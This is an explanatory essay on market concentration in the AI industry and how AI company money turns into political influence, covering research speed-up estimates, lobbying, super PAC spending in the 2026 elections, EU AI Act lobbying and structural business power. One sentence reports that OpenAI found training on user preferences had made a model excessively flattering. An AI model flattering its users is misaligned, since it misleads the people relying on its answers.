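In a simple case, a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, which spends all of it renting the cloud company's servers. The cloud company gets its $4 billion back as revenue, minus the cost of running the servers, and still owns shares in the developer. The developer gets compute it might not otherwise have been able to afford.

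This can help competition by letting a young company challenge an established one like Google, but it can also leave the young company dependent on a rival. Google, for example, supplies Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it. The LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* points out that a cloud company with its own models could favour them over those of its competitors.

The suppliers have fewer competitors than the developers do, since Nvidia dominates AI chips and three cloud companies control most of the world's AI compute. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), calls parts of this supply chain monopolistic or oligopolistic, meaning dominated by one company or a handful. LPE Project also describes TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of the most advanced chips, as a monopoly.

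Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their main argument, which is about the market for models. They agree that the chip and cloud markets are much more concentrated, but point out that AMD, Intel and Google are trying to take business from Nvidia. They add that Microsoft doesn't own OpenAI outright and that the two clash as often as they collaborate. The legal scholar Barnett (2026) similarly argues that large platforms compete with each other and with specialised developers in each part of the industry.

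Both points are fair, but competition among developers does little to weaken a supplier that has few rivals. It may strengthen the supplier, since the developers bid against each other for the same chips. Some of the profit that competition takes from the developers would go to Nvidia and TSMC rather than to the public.

### When a research lead widens by itself

Most industries have economies of scale, and many have investors who are also suppliers. AI is less usual in that the product can help design its successor.

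Whether progress speeds up as a result depends on which of two opposing effects is larger. Each advance helps researchers work faster, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next advance takes more work. Suppose the first doubling of a model's capability takes 12 months, and each later one takes 1.4 times as much work as the one before. If each doubling also makes research 1.6 times as fast, the second takes 12 × 1.4 ÷ 1.6 = 10.5 months and the third takes 9.2, so progress accelerates. If each doubling makes research only 1.2 times as fast, the second takes 14 months and the third 16.3, so progress slows. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI's help had not yet outweighed the rising difficulty in September 2026.

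Even accelerating progress doesn't necessarily put a follower further behind in time. A rival that repeats everything the leader does six months later will always be six months behind. But those six months cost it more as progress speeds up:

| Time in which capability doubles | Follower's capability, as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 71% |
| 6 months | 50% |
| 3 months | 25% |
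| 1 month | 1.6% |

The delay can grow only if the leader's research benefits from something its rivals lack, such as a better model that it reserves for internal use. A model on public sale helps rivals too, because their researchers can pay to use it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as observing that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the ones they sell.

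### How much AI speeds up research so far

The most detailed outside estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. In November 2026, the team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) puts the figure at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

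METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public cannot fully check this reasoning.

The size of the speed-up also depends on how the benchmarks are analysed. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods, and a fall to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. That fall could mean that Anthropic was accelerating more than its rivals, which would be an early sign of a widening lead, or that data from one company overstated the trend.

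Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, are another possible cause. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to these models. But they first appeared in late 2024, so METR's baseline already includes their first year, and they probably don't account for much of the speed-up that METR measured after it.

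Doubling the pace of progress requires researchers to become much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in this assessment.

Models become more capable through more computing power and better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of the growth. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total growth to double, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Better methods require researchers' work and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the number of chips stays on its old path, progress rises with the square root of the work, so a threefold improvement takes nine times as much work. Cotra arrives at a range of four to nine times, then raises her best guess to about ten because the easiest ideas have gone. Anthropic's staff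 informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra stresses that her figure is very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumption that work and experiments matter equally.

OpenAI uses a narrower measure, the share of delegated tasks that its AI agents complete without help. For tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours, the estimated share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, The Rundown AI reports a rise from 13% to 35%. Researchers may also have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate, so better models may account for only part of the increase.

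The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that serves models to users (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). OpenAI warned in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that overall progress would probably lag behind such measures because many bottlenecks could slow research.

A company's code output can also grow much faster than its research output. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output if each line was as useful as before, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

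The best evidence on the other side comes from a test of whether AI can invent a new method by itself. The research group Epoch AI asked models to find a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Newer models, which already knew about the method, did better but did not fully solve the task. Epoch AI also tested six models on its staff's everyday work, and none met the standard it sets for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

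METR and Epoch AI could both be right, because AI can speed up research without having the ideas. If so, the speed-up has a limit. Suppose researchers used to spend 20% of their time finding ideas and judging results, and AI can't help with that part. Even if AI did everything else instantly, they would be only five times as fast. Cotra's tenfold speed-up would require that part to be no more than 10% of the old working time. Epoch AI's invention test covered a single technique and used models weaker than the ones Anthropic now has, so it doesn't measure how large that part is today. A lead in research is most likely to widen by itself if the part AI can't help with keeps shrinking.

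### The case that AI is not a natural monopoly

In 2023, Vipra and Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. Others added that popular products would collect more data from their users, which would improve the models and attract still more users. The philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib reject both arguments.

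A monopolist usually raises prices or lets quality slip, but AI companies have lowered prices and improved quality. OpenAI's o3 model cost $10 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads), while GPT-5, its more capable successor, cost $1.25 in August 2025. Two newcomers, OpenAI and Anthropic, also overtook Google, even though in 2017 Google had money, computing power and the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which its researchers had just invented.

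The best-known ranking of models has changed just as quickly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis on 28 October 2026. Three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places. Goldstein and Salib count four companies (Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) that could plausibly have claimed to have the best model at some point in the preceding two or three years.

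Their main structural argument is about "fast followers", which produce nearly the same thing a little later for much less money. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $125 million two years later. They argue that if the cost of laying railway track had fallen that quickly in the nineteenth century, railways would have been a less troublesome monopoly, because a competitor could soon have built the same line cheaply.

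Followers also benefit because capability rises with compute according to a power law. If, for illustration, capability were proportional to compute raised to the power 0.1, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would still reach 79% of the leader's capability. Goldstein and Salib estimate that the best open-weight models are about six months behind the frontier, and many of them are free. A leader can therefore charge high prices only for what its newest model can do that open-weight models can't.

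Goldstein and Salib think that user data matters less than it used to. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts difficult problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This requires good problems and practice environments more than millions of conversations. Too much training on users' preferences can even do harm. In 2025 OpenAI found that such training had made one of its models excessively flattering. Goldstein and Salib add that customers have different tastes, so several companies can survive even if one is better on average.

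Goldstein and Salib argue that a little market power may be useful. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, showed that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to stay alert but can still profit from a discovery for a while. A six-month lead might provide about the right reward, and Goldstein and Salib would leave the market for models alone for now. Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t* observes that after several years of regulatory investigations, durable market power has been hard to find.

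This is a strong argument against the claim that one company must end up with the whole market, but parts of it are weaker as a prediction about the next few years. A lower price per token doesn't always make a task cheaper, because reasoning models can use many more tokens on it. DeepSeek's $5 million figure also excludes the research that made its training run possible, though Goldstein and Salib reply that anyone can now copy the result without repeating that research.

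The six-month gap is the weakest part of the argument. If progress is now twice as fast, as METR estimates for Anthropic, a six-month lag matters as much as a one-year lag used to, unless the followers have sped up as well. Competition also erodes the profit from last year's abilities first. If the newest models speed up research most, followers can't yet copy the leader's most valuable advantage.

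### Does competition among five companies disperse power?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI compete hard, but even a market split equally among five companies counts as highly concentrated under the US competition agencies' 2023 merger guidelines. The agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding up the results. Five companies with 20% each score 5 × 20² = 2,000, above the threshold of 1,800. The five AI companies also differ in strength. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, while Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44.

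Competition limits each company's power over its customers. If one company raises its prices or refuses to serve a hospital, the hospital needs only one willing competitor to switch to. But competition can make things worse for people outside the market, because four companies that would prefer to slow down may not dare to if a fifth refuses. Having five suppliers then gives the public no more influence over the pace of development than having one would.

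In Jackson and Kanik's economic model (*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, 2026), a monopolist charges more for AI than competing companies would, so businesses adopt it more slowly. Total output is lower than under competition, but wages fall less for workers whose jobs AI can do. Reducing one company's market power could therefore make the disruption arrive sooner and increase the number of people who need government help at the same time.

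Open-weight models disperse power more than competition among the five does, because a developer cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it. A university or a small country can run one without permission. But it still needs chips, probably from Nvidia, or rented servers, probably from one of three cloud companies. If the models are also some months behind the frontier, their users have little say over what happens there.

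Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which AI companies have no market power but are still "immensely powerful". In their scenario, the world economy grows to $672 trillion a year by 2045, and the four leading AI companies have automated about 6% of it. Each has annual revenue of $10 trillion, roughly 15 times that of Walmart or Amazon today, but competition holds its profit margin to 1%. Wealth inequality may even fall, because most of the gains go to other people.

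An economist looking only at prices and profits would find little wrong in that world, but each company would do work worth about 1.5% of world output, and few governments could easily let one stop. A 1% profit margin would also leave each company with $100 billion a year, about 6,000 times what Google spent on lobbying in 2014.

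## How company money becomes political influence

Profits on that scale affect a government only when someone turns them into something officials want or fear. In the United States, companies can pay lobbyists, hire people who have worked in government, fund election campaigns, or give to groups that don't disclose their donors. AI companies and their investors did all of these in the run-up to the 2026 elections.

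### Lobbying

Lobbyists meet officials and their staff, explain how a bill would affect a client, and often supply draft wording. A congressional aide who covers AI along with several other subjects may welcome the help. Henshall (2024) reported in *Time* that many companies sounded cooperative about regulation in public, then argued for permissive or voluntary rules in closed meetings. Federal law requires companies to report every quarter how much they spent on lobbying and which subjects they raised, but not what they asked for, so their disclosures would not show this difference.

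Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Amazon spent $17.89 million and Google's parent, Alphabet, $13.10 million. OpenAI and Anthropic spend much less, but their spending is growing quickly. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier. The second-quarter figures below come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and, for Anthropic, from a combined total in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

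| Federal lobbying, $ million | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Google | 2.9 | 3.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Meta again spent the most on lobbying among the large technology companies in the third quarter, at $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) found in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (October 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. POGO's and Stan's figures both show a steep rise, but they probably count different things, since POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter and Stan's figures imply less than $5.2 million.

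These totals also include a lot of lobbying that has little to do with frontier AI, such as Meta's lobbying on online child safety and privacy. Many companies outside the AI industry also lobby about AI. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counted more than 3,500 lobbyists working on AI in 2025, but only 30% of them worked for software and services companies. The rest worked for hospitals, banks, film studios, arms manufacturers and others, whose interests often conflict with those of AI developers. Civil-rights groups and groups worried about AI risk lobby too, but Truthout found that they have far less to spend.

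OpenAI spends $1.2 million a quarter on lobbying, only about 0.02% of its revenue, but Zingales's test is what a company gets for its money. Nvidia may have got a good return. Its lobbying budget grew sevenfold in 2025, to $4.9 million, and the White House reversed its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. But Nvidia's chief executive also made his case to Trump in person, and the administration had its own reasons to want the exports. Outsiders cannot tell how much the lobbyists contributed to the reversal.

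### The revolving door

Some lobbyists are valuable because of who they know. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24% on average. The lobbyist knew as much about policy as before, so clients had apparently been paying for the connection.

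*AI Lobby Expands* reports that OpenAI had 15 outside lobbyists by 2024, including the former senator Norm Coleman. Anthropic later hired Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked on technology at the National Security Council. The Trump administration has also drawn AI advisers from industry, including Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, a former executive at the AI company Scale AI.

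A government that refused to hire anyone from the industry would understand AI even less than it does now. But officials may treat a company gently because they hope to work there, the implied promise Zingales describes, or because they have come to see its problems as their own. The handful of job moves above can't show how often this happens, and none is evidence that the person did anything improper.

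### Super PACs and undisclosed donations

American companies may not give money to candidates for federal office. But since the Supreme Court decided *Citizens United v. FEC* in 2010, they have been able to spend unlimited amounts on elections independently of candidates. Most of the money goes through super PACs, campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate that spending with them. For example, a super PAC can run advertisements against a legislator every night for a month, provided it doesn't plan them with the legislator's opponent.

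Super PACs have to name their donors, but a donor can avoid being named by giving to a nonprofit that then funds the super PAC. The public record lists only the nonprofit. Campaigners call this "dark money". Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by *The Intercept*. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

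Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and dark money groups before the midterm elections. The super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). These figures should not be added together, because the first covers donations to the groups and the second covers the groups' spending on those federal races. Some of the difference was still in the bank after the election. AI super PACs on both sides also spent money on state elections, according to Chenoweth's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026).

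Two networks did most of the spending. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with around $100 million. Its donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The network supports light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Public First, a rival network that started a few months later, supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic has also given millions to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that the money isn't used on elections. The condition matters, but a nonprofit whose other work is already funded can more easily raise election money elsewhere.

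Campaign Legal Center thinks the AI donors are copying the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, amassed a huge fund before the 2024 elections and used it to punish candidates who favoured strict rules. The method relies on scaring legislators as much as on defeating them. Suppose a legislator thinks that sponsoring an AI bill carries a 10% chance of attracting an $8 million attack, and that the attack would have a 50% chance of unseating her. Sponsoring the bill then carries a 5% risk of losing her seat. Hundreds of other legislators can make the same calculation after the super PAC has paid for only one attack. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, says that AI super PACs are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future chose a New York state legislator as its example.

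### The primary in New York's 12th District

New York's 12th congressional district covers a wealthy part of Manhattan and votes heavily for Democrats, so the winner of the Democratic primary nearly always goes to Congress. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, was one of the candidates to replace its retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. Bores was an author of the RAISE Act, a New York law that requires the largest AI developers to report dangerous incidents to the state.

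Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and supporters of AI regulation then spent even more defending him. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five commercials in a single break during one televised debate were about him. Think Big, a group funded by the AI industry, paid for one that accused him of being "bought and sold" by corporate interests. Another, supporting him, had a robotic voice that introduced itself as the AI super PAC built to destroy him.

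Published totals for the race differ because they count different groups. Rogelberg's $27 million includes $19 million from all the pro-safety super PACs that backed Bores. Sledge used Federal Election Commission records and counted only the two main networks, Leading the Future and Public First, which together spent $21.3 million. Subtracting Leading the Future's share leaves about $13 million for Public First. This matches the figure in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, but Stan puts it at about $15 million.

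On 23 June 2026 Bores lost to another state assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. No AI company had spent much to elect Lasher. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act himself and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech he told the two companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

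The $8 million spent against Bores and the $10 million that former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed in support of Lasher nearly matched the $19 million spent on Bores's side. Lasher was also Nadler's chosen successor and the favourite. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode, argues that the attacks helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before they began and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is not neutral, and little-known candidates often rise during a campaign. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

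Other legislators could draw mixed lessons from the race. Writing an AI law can bring an $8 million attack, but it can also bring $19 million in support and national fame. The winner favours much the same rules. On the same day in Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a state senate nomination after defying White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill and campaigning against super PAC money.

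### The November results

After New York, Leading the Future became more careful. The two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, where money can earn some gratitude from the winner but doesn't change who sits in Congress.

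The competitive race it spent most on was in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million to support the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans backed by either network in close races also lost. Voters in many places rejected data centres through ballot measures. Before the vote, OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

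The losses are weaker evidence about AI money than they seem, because Republicans did badly in 2026 no matter who paid for their advertisements. According to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), which tracks official filings, the largest super PAC aligned with Senate Republicans spent $345 million on the general election, and 3% of that backed winners. Its Democratic counterpart spent $282 million, and 100% backed winners. The figure was 22% for Defend American Jobs, part of the cryptocurrency industry's operation that had looked effective in 2024.

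According to the same tracker, the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, or 69%. Donors prefer likely winners, so this doesn't show that money wins elections. An $8 million campaign is most likely to change the result in a low-turnout primary where few voters know the candidates. The AI networks spent most of their money in primaries, but they didn't get a clear victory in the most closely watched one.

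### Two networks that want opposite rules

Super PACs are spending heavily on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. By late June, pro-safety groups had spent nearly $28 million and pro-innovation groups $22 million, according to Rogelberg. Much criticism of AI money overlooks this split and treats the industry as one interest. In POGO's report, for example, the head of a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety says that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

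One explanation for the split is that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about the dangers of AI. Another is that regulation benefits their company. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is meant to oversee. An established company can sometimes use costly rules to keep out newcomers. But the RAISE Act puts its main duties on the largest developers, including Anthropic, so it is poorly suited to that. Motives are hard to prove, and both explanations could be partly true.

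The split between the two networks makes it harder for the industry to get a single outcome, since a legislator can find a rich AI company on either side of an argument about safety law. It does less to spread out the power to decide what gets debated. Both networks depend on people who have made fortunes from AI, and neither represents voters who want development to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic also agree on some important matters. For example, both lobby the government to make it easier to build data centres and power plants.

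### Culpepper's quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper gave a general account of when business wins. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers care intensely about these rules because they can lose their jobs in a takeover, but most voters never think about the rules. Culpepper found that organised managers usually got the rules they wanted, even when the government, left or right, wanted something else.

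His explanation depends on salience, meaning how much attention an issue gets from ordinary voters. When salience is low, a politician gains no votes by mastering the subject, and few newspapers assign a reporter to it. Politicians and journalists then rely on people who already understand the subject, and those people mostly work for the companies. Business does best if an informal body, such as an expert working group, writes the rules. When salience rises, politicians have a reason to oppose business and journalists have a reason to look for other experts. Executive pay became salient in several countries, and managers then found it much harder to control.

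AI fits the theory fairly well. A group funded by the AI industry paid for the advertisement that called Bores "bought and sold", but the advertisement was about corporate money. Avoiding the sponsor's subject can let a campaign punish an opponent without making voters think about that subject. This failed in New York because reporters focused on the sponsor. Something similar happened in Congress in 2025, when Republicans attached a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a huge tax and spending bill and then had to remove it at the last minute, according to Bloomberg Government.

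But AI was still a low priority for most voters in 2026. It ranked 29th of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, although it had risen in importance faster than any other. Culpepper's theory would therefore predict that the companies lose a few highly publicized fights but get their way on most of the details. The White House pact of September 2026, which executives and officials settled among themselves, looks like an example of the companies getting their way.

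The theory that business tends to win when the public pays little attention becomes circular if someone judges attention by whether business won. Culpepper avoided this by measuring attention separately, using counts of newspaper articles. Nobody has yet done the same for a full set of AI decisions, so the American cases illustrate the theory more than they test it. The European Union provides a better comparison because the same law was obscure at first, then famous, then obscure again.

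### Lobbying over the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when few voters had heard of large language models. In 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a document saying that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself "high-risk", the category with the heaviest legal duties. *Time* published the document in June 2023. The text that the European Parliament approved that month did not put general-purpose models in that category.

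After ChatGPT made AI front-page news, the European Parliament added separate duties for the models behind such products to the draft AI Act. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with codes of conduct written by the companies themselves. Two AI developers, France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, had lobbied for lighter treatment. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it. The three governments failed, and the final law has binding duties for all general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful.

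The industry had much better access throughout. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders in 2023. Companies and trade associations had 84 of them, civil society groups 12, and academics one. The companies still lost the argument over exemption that year, so access alone did not decide the outcome.

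The law left many details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted between September 2024 and July 2025. Around a thousand people took part, but hardly anyone outside the field followed the work. Model developers had their own workshops with the drafters, while most civil society participants could only join large online meetings and submit written comments. Over successive drafts, several risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, moved from the list that developers must always assess to one they should only consider. Culpepper would expect this sort of result from a technical working group.

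Even so, the companies didn't get everything they wanted. The final code calls for detailed safety reports from the most advanced developers and, in many cases, evaluations by outsiders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign at all, which suggests that the companies had not simply written the code for themselves. Public attention seems to have affected how much the industry could change the code, but the drafters' independence and the binding law behind it also limited the industry's influence.

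### Does policy follow money?

The best-known general test is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they supported a specific change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among middle-income people and among people at the 90th income percentile, who earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars. They also recorded the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and whether the government made the change within four years.

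Considered separately, the preferences of affluent people, interest groups and average citizens each correlated with what the government did. Gilens and Page then put all three into one statistical model to estimate the effect of each with the others held constant. On their scale, the effect was 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens, which is indistinguishable from zero. The government adopted a change about 18% of the time when only a fifth of affluent people favoured it, and 45% of the time when four-fifths did.

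Other researchers reanalysed the data and found a less dramatic result. The preferences of middle-income and affluent people correlate at 0.78, so a model can easily attribute one group's influence to the other. Omar Bashir showed in 2015, partly with simulated data, that the original model tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens. The model also explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. *When Do the Rich Win?*, by J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017), compared the majority position in each group. The majorities agreed on 1,594 of 1,779 questions. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%.

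Gilens and Page answer that getting the policy you want is different from having influence over it. If your neighbour controls the thermostat and likes the same temperature as you, you will usually be comfortable without having any say. That is a fair point, but it means that the harm to average citizens is concentrated in the minority of cases where the groups disagree. AI regulation may not be one of those cases. In the polls reported earlier, large majorities of the public wanted stricter rules, so many affluent people must want them too. Someone at the 90th income percentile also has little in common with a donor who can give $25 million.

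The findings on interest groups are more relevant to AI companies. For each proposal, Gilens and Page calculated a net score:

ln(groups in favour + 1) − ln(groups against + 1)

Groups that felt less strongly counted as half. If six groups strongly support a proposal and none oppose it, the score is ln 7 − ln 1, or about 1.95. If the same six split evenly, the score is ln 4 − ln 4, or zero, and they have no net influence in the model. A fight between Leading the Future and Public First over safety rules is closer to the even split, while faster permits for data centres are closer to the first case among AI companies, although local residents and environmental groups may oppose them.

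None of this measures money directly. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues came closer in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), which followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington for four years. The side that spent more on lobbying won only slightly more than half the time, partly because rich organisations often lobby on both sides of an issue and partly because most attempts to change a policy fail, whoever pays for them.

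Political donations seem to help donors get meetings with officials. In a field experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members who had donated to campaigns. The group told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that these members were donors. Senior officials attended more than three times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors. This access may be most valuable on technical questions that get little public attention, where the official has not yet formed an opinion and may hear from nobody else.

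A company can also block a new rule more easily than it can get one passed. In Gilens and Page's data, even changes that about 80% of the public favoured became policy only 43% of the time. At that rate, the independent safety standards that Americans heavily favour in polls would have slightly less than an even chance of becoming law within four years.

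## Why governments come to depend on the firms they oversee

Governments rely on companies for investment, jobs, tax revenue and services, so officials have their own reasons to avoid upsetting them. A company may therefore be able to stop a new rule without lobbyists or a super PAC. Political scientists call this influence the structural power of business.

### Lindblom's prison

The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained how structural power works in *The Market as Prison* (1982). A government can order a company to stop polluting a river, but it can't normally order the company to build a factory. It has to make building worthwhile. Suppose a state proposes a tax on data centres:

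1. A developer expected a planned data centre to return 8% a year, and its investors want at least 7%. With the tax, the expected return is 6.5%.
2. The developer cancels the project, and other companies with similar sums do the same.
3. Builders lose work, towns lose revenue and share prices fall.
4. Voters blame the government for the slowdown.
5. Officials drop the tax. The next time, they expect the same trouble and don't propose one.

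Lindblom compared the market to a prison because some reforms automatically trigger punishment. Nobody has to threaten the government or coordinate with anyone else, and the developer may have no interest in politics. Lindblom thought the punishment also confined people's thinking, since they stop considering reforms that would trigger it.

Business disliked the idea, and the oil company Mobil paid for an advertisement disputing an earlier version of it. A more serious problem is that the last step leaves no evidence, because a tax that officials were afraid to propose looks the same as a tax that nobody wanted. Governments also pass many laws that companies oppose. In 1970, for example, the United States set up new federal agencies for environmental protection and workplace safety. Lindblom's answer was that a government can offset strict rules with financial help, so that companies keep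 investing.

*Politics is no Match for Business* gives the recent example of Tesla's dealings with the German state of Brandenburg, where it built a giant factory. Tesla could have built elsewhere, and a firm with that option is much harder for a government to pressure. In October 2008 the US Treasury pushed nine large banks into accepting public money, including some that didn't want it, while in Britain HSBC refused. Culpepper and Raphael Reinke argued in a 2014 study of the bailouts that the American banks couldn't risk angering their regulators because they earned most of their money at home, whereas HSBC earned most of its money abroad.

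AI companies also warn that costly rules will drive development to less restrictive places (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026, *The Digital Gorilla*). The warning is fairly credible when a single state or town wants to restrict data centres, because a company can build across the border. It is less credible against a national law on models sold in the United States, because a developer that moved its staff to Dubai would still have to obey that law or give up its American customers.

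### How much the American economy depends on AI

In November 2026, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, estimated how much the United States would lose if the AI boom ended. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), he used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which data-centre spending had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above that trend by 1.3% of GDP. About 1 percentage point of this went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output, and the building boom by itself had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

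Rising share prices also increased spending, because people who own shares spend more when they feel richer. With this effect included, GDP was about 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower. If the building boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. That would be unpleasant, but well short of a recession. Furman stresses that this is only one model.

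A much larger figure had circulated a year earlier, when Fortune (2025) reported Furman's calculation that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025. The 92% measures where growth occurred, while the 0.3% is an estimate of what would have been missing without the boom. Furman said at the time that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower without it, so other industries would have grown more. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues also found a sharp rise in data-centre investment but only small effects on jobs and productivity so far.

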